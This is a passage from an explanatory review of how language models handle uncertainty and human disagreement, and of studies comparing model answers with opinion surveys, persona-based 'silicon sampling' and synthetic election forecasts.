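A researcher who sees only the 50/50 answer cannot tell which row applies. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) proves a general version of this. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the true one. For a 50/50 answer, this divergence is zero if people split evenly and 1 bit if they are unanimous. No formula that uses only the model's probabilities can distinguish these cases. The uninformed model's 0.28 bits are the average divergence over all the shares possible under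 that model.

The last two columns of the table show what would separate the models, which is a second person's answer to the same question. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. They trained models on pairs of independent answers to each input, and let the model see one answer while it predicted the other. A model that already has the right shares gains nothing from the first answer, so any change in its prediction reveals ignorance. The variance of its belief about the share is

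p(yes) × [p(yes | another person said yes) − p(yes)]

This is 0 for the informed model and 0.5 × (0.667 − 0.5) = 0.083 for the uninformed one.

The method needs at least two answers per input. As Ahdritz and colleagues explain, if each scan has only one doctor's label, a set of ambiguous scans looks the same as an even mix of clear ones. Two labels per scan distinguish these cases, because doctors often disagree about the ambiguous scans and never about the clear ones. The guarantee also requires the model's predictions of pairs to be calibrated. Showing an ordinary chatbot one respondent's answer and asking for another's would be a weaker test, because the chatbot might simply copy the first answer from the prompt.

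### Disagreement between people and doubt within a person

The informed model's 50/50 answer can describe different populations. In one, half the people would always say yes and half would always say no. In another, everyone is undecided and would say yes half the times they were asked. A survey that asks each person once would find an even split in both, and two people chosen at random would agree half the time.

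To tell these populations apart, researchers would have to ask the same people again, ideally after they had forgotten their first answers. People with settled views would give the same answer every time, and undecided people would repeat theirs half the time. The decomposition above also works here, with persons in place of possible shares. If half the people say yes 90 per cent of the time and the other half say yes 10 per cent of the time, the total is 1 bit, of which 0.47 bits are doubt within persons and 0.53 bits are disagreement between them.

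Researchers can also ask people how sure they are. Baan and colleagues mention earlier work that trained models on individual annotators' confidence scores, and response times may also indicate individual doubt. The difference between individual doubt and disagreement among people matters to a campaign trying to persuade voters, because an even split in a survey could mean that nearly everyone is open to persuasion or that nobody is. A model could match the survey perfectly without providing any information about which is true.

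### Giving model doubt its own measure

Baan and colleagues propose that the output distribution represent human disagreement and that developers measure model doubt separately. For a post that divides readers, the model would assign "offensive" a probability of 55 per cent and also report how reliable that estimate is. If the post used slang that was rare in the training data, the model could decline to answer.

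They suggest several ways to measure a model's doubt. A second model could learn to predict the first one's errors. Developers could also treat the model's parameters as uncertain, or train several models and see how much they disagree. Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. For the distribution itself, they want data with several annotations per text and information about who the annotators are.

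Their proposal does not require every task to allow disagreement. They cite a distinction between annotation projects that collect annotators' own beliefs and those whose guidelines prescribe one belief. In the second kind, variation in labels is error by definition, so developers can reasonably train the model's probabilities to track correctness.

Some later work merges the two quantities. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu and colleagues train the confidence score to match the annotators' agreement, which leaves no separate signal for when the model does not understand the post. A confidence of 0.6 could mean that the model predicts disagreement over a joke or that it is guessing about unfamiliar slang. The labels are also coarse, because the majority share among five annotators can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

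### Why the boundary moves

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what information the model receives, which challenges the proposal's assumption of a stable boundary between human disagreement and model doubt. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman in which two classes overlap when a model has one feature but become separable when it has a second. Adding the second feature turns aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty into epistemic (reducible) uncertainty.

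Opinion surveys have this problem because a population is a mixture of subgroups. In the invented survey on income gaps, the entropy of the public's answers was 1.93 bits, but the entropies within its two equal groups were 1.54 and 1.95 bits, an average of 1.75. Stating the respondent's group in the prompt therefore removes an average of 0.18 bits of apparently irreducible disagreement. Adding age, religion and earlier answers might remove more, and no uncertainty would remain about the answer of a known person with a settled view. Human disagreement is therefore irreducible only for a randomly chosen member of a stated population, given stated information about that person. Baan and colleagues' proposal can still work if both the population and the information are stated.

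A classifier that only counts swear words will never recognise a politely worded insult, however many examples it is trained on. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes two schools of thought about such errors. One counts them as aleatoric because more data cannot remove them from that type of model, while the other counts them as epistemic because a better type of model could. Researchers also disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty a model has when it assigns all its probability to shares of 0 and 100 per cent. By mutual information the uncertainty is at the maximum, but by a rival definition it is close to zero, because only two possibilities remain.

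*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, conflicts with the usual definition of it as uncertainty that more data can reduce. In Young's example, a hidden coin toss fixes the answer to one question, but all the training data concern a second question whose answers reveal nothing about the toss. Mutual information counts the full bit of uncertainty about the toss as epistemic. More of the same training data would never reduce it, but a single answer to the first question would remove it. Language models could have the same problem with people who publish nothing online. If a corpus holds no evidence about their views, more web pages of the same kind will not help, but a small survey might.

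*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use these two words for too many different quantities. It adds that the "aleatoric" term in the decomposition is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and may be far off. For example, the uninformed model's estimate is 0.72 bits, but the remaining uncertainty would be 0 bits if the model learned that people were unanimous and 1 bit if it learned that they were evenly split.

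### Attempts to separate the two

In image classifiers, the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues report a 2024 benchmark in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The "epistemic" estimates predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as the "aleatoric" ones. A high correlation could arise if hard images both divide people and confuse models, but even then neither estimate isolates one source of uncertainty.

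Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in the position paper *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, found a similar link in an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to measure doubt. They trained five classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixed in pictures of house numbers. The classifiers did not consistently disagree more about the unfamiliar pictures. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that developers should also model whether an input belongs to the domain of the training data. Young adds a theoretical caution that if training drives all the members of an ensemble to the same predictions, their disagreement falls to zero even when they all lack the relevant information.

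Tomov and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models. They took questions with several correct answers, such as naming one component of the fire triangle, and estimated the true distribution of answers from how often Wikipedia mentions each one. The fire triangle estimate was 35 per cent heat, 36 per cent fuel and 29 per cent oxygen. They then tested how often a measure of doubt could identify which of two questions had the larger gap between the model's answer distribution and the true one. Chance is 0.50. Disagreement within an ensemble of three language models scored 0.85 to 0.87 on trivia questions with one correct answer. On the two sets of questions with several correct answers, it scored only 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.58 to 0.60.

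The measures work on ordinary trivia because each question has one correct answer, so any probability on other answers is an error. When several answers are correct, a wide spread may be right. Methods that use the network's internal activations did little better, scoring 0.56 to 0.65 on the set where the ensemble was at chance. These results are strong evidence against using spread to measure doubt, although the true distributions came from counts of text, not from people's opinions.

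Much other work on language models avoids the problem by choosing questions with clear answers. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) treats ambiguity and inconsistent labels as negligible to focus on epistemic uncertainty. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compare 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and computer code. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, estimate how far a model's internal state is from its state under an ideal prompt, and judge the estimate by how well it identifies wrong answers. A good result on that test does not show that the method can identify a correct estimate of divided public opinion.

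*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes another approach, aimed at ambiguous wording, which generates several clarifications of a question and measures how much the answers vary between them. This can help when people disagree because they understood a question differently, but it cannot remove disagreement over a clear question about values, such as whether the government should reduce income gaps.

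Training on pairs of answers has the best theoretical support as a way to separate a model's ignorance from human disagreement. Johnson and colleagues tested it on artificial language tasks and on images that many people had labelled. On the images, it estimated the model's ignorance better than several existing methods. Ahdritz and colleagues also separated the two usefully on images. Opinion surveys could supply the pairs, since they already contain thousands of answers to each question. However, they cover far fewer questions than an image collection has images, and a model trained on them would have to generalise to questions that no pollster has asked.

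## Comparing a model's own answers with opinion surveys

Researchers test whether a model's probabilities match a population's opinions by giving the model survey questions that people have already answered, without telling it whom to imitate. They compare the probability the model gives each answer with the share of people in each of many groups who chose it, and report which group matches most closely. Later work found that a group can match most closely simply because its members are evenly divided.

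### American groups

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. The questions cover subjects such as guns, privacy, health and personal relationships, and each poll typically has thousands of respondents. For each question, the researchers calculated the distribution of answers among all respondents and within each of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. They used Pew's weights to correct for sampling bias.

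They then gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and read the token probabilities of the answer letters. For each model and group, they averaged the alignment score over the questions:

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W/(N − 1)]

Here W is the Wasserstein distance on one question, and N is the number of options, leaving out "Refused".

The opinions of all 60 human groups were closer to the American public's than any model's were. For comparison, Santurkar and colleagues also measured how far apart human groups were on divisive subjects. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats were from Republicans on climate change. Some models trained with human feedback were further from the public than base models were. For example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 was further away than its base model, davinci.

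The base models' answers came closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people, a profile that Santurkar and colleagues compared with OpenAI's description of its crowdworkers. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models, so human feedback does not always produce this shift. All the models poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. OpenAI's crowdworkers included almost no one over 65, which might explain why its feedback-trained models matched older people poorly, but not why the base models did too.

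The closest group also depended on the subject. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were generally closest to liberals, but on religion they were closest to conservatives. Text-davinci-003 typically assigned more than 99 per cent of the probability to a single option, and its answers resembled the most common answers of liberals and moderates more than the spread of opinion in those groups. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of about 99 per cent.

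### Countries

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with human feedback and a written set of principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

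They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance is the square root of the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the answers, so the two studies' scores are not comparable. In the invented example on income gaps, the model and survey had an alignment score of 0.83, and their similarity on this measure is 0.78 (with base-2 logarithms).

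The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Durmus and colleagues think the likely cause is that the model's training text and feedback were mostly in English, but they did not test models with different training text. They did compare different amounts of human-feedback training and were surprised to find no strong effect on which populations the model resembled.

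Even where the model was closest, individual answers could be far off. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent. In the surveys, 41.2 per cent of Americans and 83.1 per cent of Russians chose that answer. The model also gave a probability of 0.8 per cent to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31 per cent of people in each country held.

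### Newer models and other kinds of judgement

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models with people in 66 countries and regions, using 144 World Values Survey questions and the OpinionQA alignment score. They asked the models to state a distribution of answers instead of reading token probabilities. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.817 with China when the prompt was in English. Its lowest scores were with Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788).

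In this study, translation did help. Asking in Chinese raised the models' average score with China from 0.812 to 0.837, and asking in German raised the score with Germany from 0.841 to 0.861. The study differs from that of Durmus and colleagues in its models, readout and use of the survey's own translations, so it is unclear which difference explains the different results. On 75 questions that the survey had repeated over the years, the models' answers were closest to the most recent survey answers.

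*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models' token probabilities with Pew surveys of 12 countries and territories in Asia. GPT-4o-Mini had an alignment score of 0.952 on questions that did not mention religion and 0.902 on those that did. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 0.946 and 0.899. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the models represent religious views poorly, but the evidence from these two models is mixed. GPT-4o-Mini scored slightly lower on demographic questions (0.888) than on religious ones, and two distance measures that ignore the order of the answers changed little on the religious questions.

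The evidence from smaller open models is stronger. For example, on religious questions, the smallest Llama 3.2 model's answers had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.88 (the maximum is 1) from those of the public in Taiwan. Asking in Chinese reduced the divergence only to 0.81.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, studied statements that might seem too obvious to divide people. They asked 2,046 people to each rate 50 random statements from a set of 4,407, and asked 35 models to rate the whole set. Participants answered whether they agreed with each statement and whether most other people would. People still disagreed about some statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which only 12 of 21 people agreed with.

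The researchers treated each model's probability of "yes" as the share of a simulated population that agreed. They scored each statement by taking the geometric mean of two measures, how close the population was to unanimity and how well its members predicted the majority view. For instance, 86 per cent of the people surveyed agreed that experience is imperative to run a country, and 95 per cent expected others to agree, giving the statement a score of 83 per cent. GPT-3.5's figures for the same statement were 95 and 40 per cent, giving a score of 60 per cent.

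Across all the statements, the best models' scores correlated at 0.43 with the human scores, compared with 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.13 for the newer GPT-4o. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. This baseline probably understates the gap between models and people, because each half has only about 11 or 12 ratings per statement, which makes both halves' scores noisy. The full sample has a reliability of 0.75 by the Spearman–Brown formula, so a model with exactly the right scores would reach a correlation of about 0.87, the square root of 0.75.

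Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model as a single respondent. They scored it by how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it predicted that majority correctly. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5 per cent of people.

### Answer order

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested whether models choose survey answers by their meaning or by their position. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance and employment. The survey's data include answers from about 3.2 million people.

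Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. A model that resembled the population would therefore have high entropy on the first question and low entropy on the second. But each base model had similar entropy on both, and entropy varied much more between models than between questions.

The researchers then repeated each question with the options in different orders, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. If a question has k options and the model responds only to their meaning, it should choose A with an average probability of 1/k, because each option is labelled A equally often. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call any excess over 1/k "A-bias". All the models had a substantial A-bias, and many smaller ones assigned nearly all their probability to one letter. With GPT-2, swapping the order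 of "male" and "female" could change which sex appeared to be heavily over-represented.

Averaging over all the answer orders cancels the position bias, but it can also produce an even split that looks like a divided population. Suppose a model always gives A 80 per cent and B 20 per cent, whatever the letters stand for. It gives "male" 80 per cent in one order and 20 per cent in the other, which averages 50 per cent. This happens to be about right for the question on sex, but the model would also average 50 per cent on the question about giving birth.

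After this correction, the base models' distributions were close to uniform on every question, regardless of model size. Post-trained models varied more between questions, but most were no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The census questions ask for facts about the respondent, so they are a strange test for a model with no assigned identity. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and models again generally scored higher with groups whose answers had higher entropy.

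### Why flat distributions favour divided groups

The alignment score itself produces this pattern when a model's distribution is flat. Suppose that a model gives 25 per cent to each of four ordered answers. One group is divided, splitting 30, 20, 20 and 30 per cent, and another mostly agrees, splitting 70, 20, 5 and 5. The model's running totals are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. The divided group's are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and the other group's are 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. The alignment scores are therefore

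divided group: 1 − (0.05 + 0 + 0.05)/3 = 0.97

agreeing group: 1 − (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20)/3 = 0.65

The model would get these scores whether it had learned that people are evenly divided, had learned nothing, or chose answer letters by position and the researcher averaged the results over different answer orders. The difference between 0.97 and 0.65 comes only from differences between the groups.

A model can even favour the agreeing group's main answer and still score higher with the divided group, as the second row of this table shows.

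| Model's probabilities for the four answers | Score with the divided group | Score with the agreeing group |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 40, 30, 15, 15 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0, 100, 0, 0 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

This offers a different explanation for some of the OpinionQA results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics were the most evenly divided groups in their categories. The base models had matched these groups best. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom the models had matched worst, were the least evenly divided. Base models may therefore have seemed to represent poorer Americans because poorer Americans disagreed more with one another on Pew's questions. Changing the order of the options, as Santurkar and colleagues did to check their results, does not remove this effect.

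The liberal shift in OpenAI's feedback-trained models is harder to explain this way. Text-davinci-003's distributions were sharp, like the last row of the table, and a sharp distribution can score higher with a group whose members agree with each other. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that position bias might have produced the shift, but Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the order of the options. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' later study, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct also did not follow the entropy pattern until the researchers corrected for option order.

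### How Mongolia came second

Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that models' answers matched survey answers from Mongolia and Slovakia surprisingly well. They suggested that the models might have picked up indirect social signals from regional media or from texts in other languages. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) gave a simpler explanation after testing OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model trained on almost no Mongolian text. When the researchers asked the model to state distributions of answers without naming a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match of the 66 countries and regions, just behind the United States. The paper attributed Mongolia's high rank to the fact that both Mongolians' answers and the model's were nearly uniform on average.

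Liu and colleagues also calculated how a uniform distribution would score for three of the countries. The last row below uses their figures to show how much of the gap between the uniform score and a perfect score OLMo closed.

| | Mongolia | United States | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's score | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.767 |
| Uniform distribution's score | 0.863 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Share of the remaining gap that OLMo closed | 18% | 46% | 7% |

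OLMo's scores with Mongolia and the United States are almost equal, but its answers beat a uniform distribution by much more for the United States. Liu and colleagues did not rule out a real resemblance to Mongolian opinion. Mongolia also ranked higher with OLMo, at 2nd, than with five other models, where it ranked from 8th to 26th. When the researchers combined OLMo's stated distribution with its token probabilities, Mongolia fell to 10th.

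GPT-5's average of 0.862 in the 2025 results is about the same as the 0.863 that a uniform distribution scores with Mongolia. In that study, Liu and colleagues used the average human distribution across countries as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as expected but matched Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia less well than expected, despite its high raw scores with all three.

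### Forced choices and ordinary answers

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that researchers use multiple-choice surveys partly because the answers are easy to compare with existing human data. But people rarely ask an assistant to pick A, B, C or D. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argue that forced choices are therefore weak evidence of the opinions users encounter. They tested up to ten models on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option.

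When the researchers listed the options but did not require a choice, four of the ten models never gave a valid answer, and one version of GPT-3.5 gave only one. Even the model that chose most often failed to do so on about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides. By contrast, Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1 to 2 per cent in OpinionQA. The studies used different models, but the method of measuring answers may also matter, because token probabilities for the answer letters give a distribution even if the model would have written something else.

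Small changes in the prompt's wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten versions, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. Its position on the political compass shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

Röttger and colleagues then asked two models for free text, such as a blog post, while still telling them to take a clear side. GPT-3.5 changed from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither made the opposite change on any statement. This suggests that the format affected the models' general tendency to agree. Both models' answers were also generally more right-leaning and libertarian in free text.

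These models were from 2023, and the compass test has no representative sample of people to compare them with. But the difference between formats also appears outside that test. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) finds that a model's closed answers can differ strongly from its open ones, and that researchers have no standard way to collect models' answers. Sorting free-text answers into the survey's options, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did, lets researchers compare them with survey data, but can lose answers that argue for both sides.

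Other studies measure which views a model will express. *POW* (2025) used indirect prompts to test 27 models from eight providers. Most were left-leaning and liberal by default, and most would not argue for authoritarian positions. The range of views a model will argue for is separate from its default position, and a survey score measures neither directly.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2026) studied the range of views within a single response, using 1,208 participants. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) describes their OvertonScore as the proportion of perspectives in the "Overton window" that appear in the model's response. The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), the score had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality, so responses that covered more views tended to be less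 neutral.

A response can cover many views without representing a population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coverage, the share of people's views that the response includes, from validity, the share of the response's views that people actually hold. If people hold five views and a response gives three of them plus one that nobody holds, coverage is 3/5 and validity is 3/4. Neither figure depends on how many people hold each view, so an assistant could describe every position on income gaps fairly without indicating whether 5 or 55 per cent of the public holds each one.

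### Comparisons that remain useful

Survey comparisons are better at showing that a model does not match a group than at showing that it represents one. On the question about democracy and the economy, the probability the Anthropic model gave to "a strong economy" was 40 percentage points below the share of Americans who chose it. The total variation distance was therefore at least 0.40, however the remaining probability was spread. If the gap remains when the options are reordered, the model's token probabilities do not match American opinion on that question, even if the United States is the country the model matches most closely on average.

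Comparisons can also show how two versions of a model differ, if researchers give both the same questions in the same range of orders. They should then check whether the newer version's answers moved towards a group's answers or only became more concentrated or more evenly spread. They can check this by comparing the model's distribution on each question with the group's distribution on a different question that has the same number of options. A model that gives every option equal probability would score just as well on average with the mismatched questions. If a real model's score also hardly falls, the score mostly reflects the shapes of the distributions rather than the opinions.

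Researchers also need to check the human survey data. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends GlobalOpinionQA for national figures and OpinionQA for subgroups. It advises checking whom the national surveys sampled, how they worded the questions, when they ran and how they weighted the answers, and, for subgroups, how many people each group contains. Santurkar and colleagues used survey weights, but the formulas in Durmus and colleagues' study and the 2025 study by Liu and colleagues count every respondent equally. If a country's sample contains too many city residents, for instance, a model could score higher by matching the sample than by matching the country's population.

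## Asking a model to answer as a member of a named group

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 70-year-old retired nurse from Ohio who votes Republican. The studies in the previous section gave no such instruction. Researchers compare the model's answers with those of real people who fit the description. This tests whether the model can produce the views of many groups on request, whichever group it resembles by default.

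A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. In the invented survey on income gaps, 55 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of an equally large second group wanted the government to do "a great deal". Suppose that a model gives exactly those shares when the prompt names the group. Suppose also that without a named group it acts as a mixture of the two, with weight w on the first. Its probability of "a great deal" is then

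55w + 15(1 − w) per cent

At w = 0.5 this is 35 per cent, the same as the public's share. At w = 1 it is 55 per cent, so the model seems to represent only the first group even though it can imitate both perfectly. A researcher could correct for this by prompting the model with personas in the same proportions as in the population, which is the approach silicon sampling relies on.

### Algorithmic fidelity

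Argyle and colleagues made the case for silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They argued that a language model's bias is fine-grained and follows demographic lines rather than leaning one way overall, so a suitable description in the prompt should bring out a particular group's answers. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately a model reproduces the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances found in a range of human groups. High fidelity requires more than matching each group's average. For instance, if frequent churchgoers in a survey are more likely to vote, the simulated churchgoers should be too.

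Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3, a base model, on the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. They described thousands of participants from the 2012 to 2020 surveys in words and had the model predict how each one voted. The predictions matched the participants' reported votes about 90 per cent of the time, according to the survey company Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), they also reported that their "silicon samples", or sets of simulated participants, reproduced the distributions of answers within subgroups and the relationships among demographics, attitudes and behaviour.

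The 90 per cent figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (2024) notes that the profiles included political ideology as well as demographics. Someone who guessed that conservatives vote Republican and liberals vote Democratic would also be right most of the time. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) therefore recommends comparing a model with a simpler method that has the same information.

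Later results were less encouraging. When Santurkar and colleagues added descriptions of groups to their prompts, alignment improved only modestly and the gaps between groups remained. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) compared synthetic answers with the American National Election Studies and found that the synthetic ones varied much less. They also compared regression coefficients, which estimate how an attitude changes with a characteristic such as age. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), 48 per cent of the coefficients differed significantly between the synthetic and human data, and 32 per cent of those, or about 15 per cent of the total, had the opposite sign, meaning that the synthetic data got the direction of the relationship wrong.

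### The survey-average baseline

A persona prompt is useful only if it adds information about the group. Researchers can test this by comparing the model with a baseline that gives every group the average answer of all survey respondents.

Suppose that 60 per cent of low-income people, 50 per cent of middle-income people and 40 per cent of high-income people support a policy. If the groups are equally large, the survey average is 50 per cent. The table compares this baseline with four invented models.

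| | Low income | Middle income | High income | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| Survey average for every group | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.7 |
| Model with differences half as large | 55% | 50% | 45% | 3.3 |
| Model with exaggerated differences | 85% | 50% | 15% | 16.7 |
| Model with reversed differences | 40% | 50% | 60% | 13.3 |
| Model with correct differences but too much support | 72% | 62% | 52% | 12.0 |

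The first three models all have the right overall average, so checking only that figure would show no error in any of them, but only the first beats the baseline. In general, suppose a group's true share is d points from the average, and a model with the right average places the group kd points from it. The model's error for that group is |k − 1| × |d|, while the baseline's is |d|. The model therefore beats the baseline only if k is between 0 and 2, meaning that it gets the direction of the difference right and less than doubles its size.

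A client who buys simulated answers for each group is paying for the differences between groups. If the model does worse than the baseline, the client would have made smaller errors by applying the overall result to everyone. However, the baseline uses the real survey's average, which nobody has for a new question. The last model in the table does worse than the baseline even though all its group differences are correct, so a worse score does not prove that a model has no information about groups.

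*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) applied this test to three leading models, using ten high-quality surveys of the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values, and the groups differed by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. With persona prompts, the models' answers for groups were less accurate than the survey average.

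In Ratto's results, the models misstated the differences between groups as well as the overall level of support. Depending on the topic, they made these differences too small or too large, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On some questions they erased differences in reported access to services while enlarging differences by education, sex and race. Two models sometimes misrepresented the same group on the same question in different ways.

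The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Some of the error for minorities could come from small survey samples, which make the human figures less precise. This explanation is weaker for people with lower incomes, who are seldom a small part of a national sample. A government agency that used these models to plan a service could be most wrong about the people who depend on it.

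A second study, *Population Fidelity*, by Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues including Ratto (2026), measured the misplaced differences directly. It used World Values Survey questions on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people, and divided respondents into as many as 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status.

For every pair of groups, Da Silva and colleagues calculated how far apart the groups' answers were in the survey and in the model. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances would be 1 if both ranked the pairs in the same order. Its median across 164 combinations of model version, question and readout was about 0.06. They also scored accuracy and the overall amount of difference between groups, but the correlation was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 combinations. Median accuracy,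 which they calculated in the same way as the alignment score, was 0.83, so a model can get a respectable alignment score with almost no correct information about which groups differ. Groups defined by seven characteristics may contain few respondents, and the resulting noise would lower the correlation even for a perfect model, but it seems unlikely to explain a value so close to zero.

### Pew's digital twins

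Companies that sell silicon samples often use "digital twins", simulated respondents that each answer from the profile of a particular person. Pew Research Center tested whether these twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they estimated public opinion poorly overall, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

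Pew's synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. Other studies found that models made groups look too similar. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found this when it tested models on two American surveys, about economic inequality and national identity.

The way researchers collect the answers could produce some of this exaggeration. Suppose 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans support a policy, and a model assigns these probabilities to every simulated member of each party. If the researcher takes only the most probable answer from each persona, all the Democrats will say yes and all the Republicans will say no, which turns a 20-point difference into a 100-point one. Drawing answers at a temperature of 1 would preserve the original shares.

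In *RADIUS*, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1,000 personas at a temperature of 0, which selects the most probable answer. When they asked how satisfied people were with their social lives, 92 per cent of the personas built from social surveys chose the same answer, compared with 47 per cent of real respondents. The personas identified the most popular answer, but most of the disagreement had disappeared. Some of it may have remained in the model's probabilities. If the personas within a group differ, a low temperature can even reverse which of two groups shows more support. Suppose half of one group's personas have a 55 per cent probability of saying yes and the other half have 5 per cent, which averages 30 per cent, while every persona in a second group has 45 per cent. Taking only the most probable answers gives 50 per cent support in the first group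 and none in the second.

### Predicting the 2026 elections

Most tests use old surveys whose results may be in the model's training data, so a good score could come from memorization. Verasight avoided this by predicting 14 competitive United States Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 elections. The company sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but it published its method, and anyone can check the forecasts against the vote.

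Verasight drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed statistical model of the population, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. It then used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. It scored the forecasts by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error across races, which gives large misses more weight.

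| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

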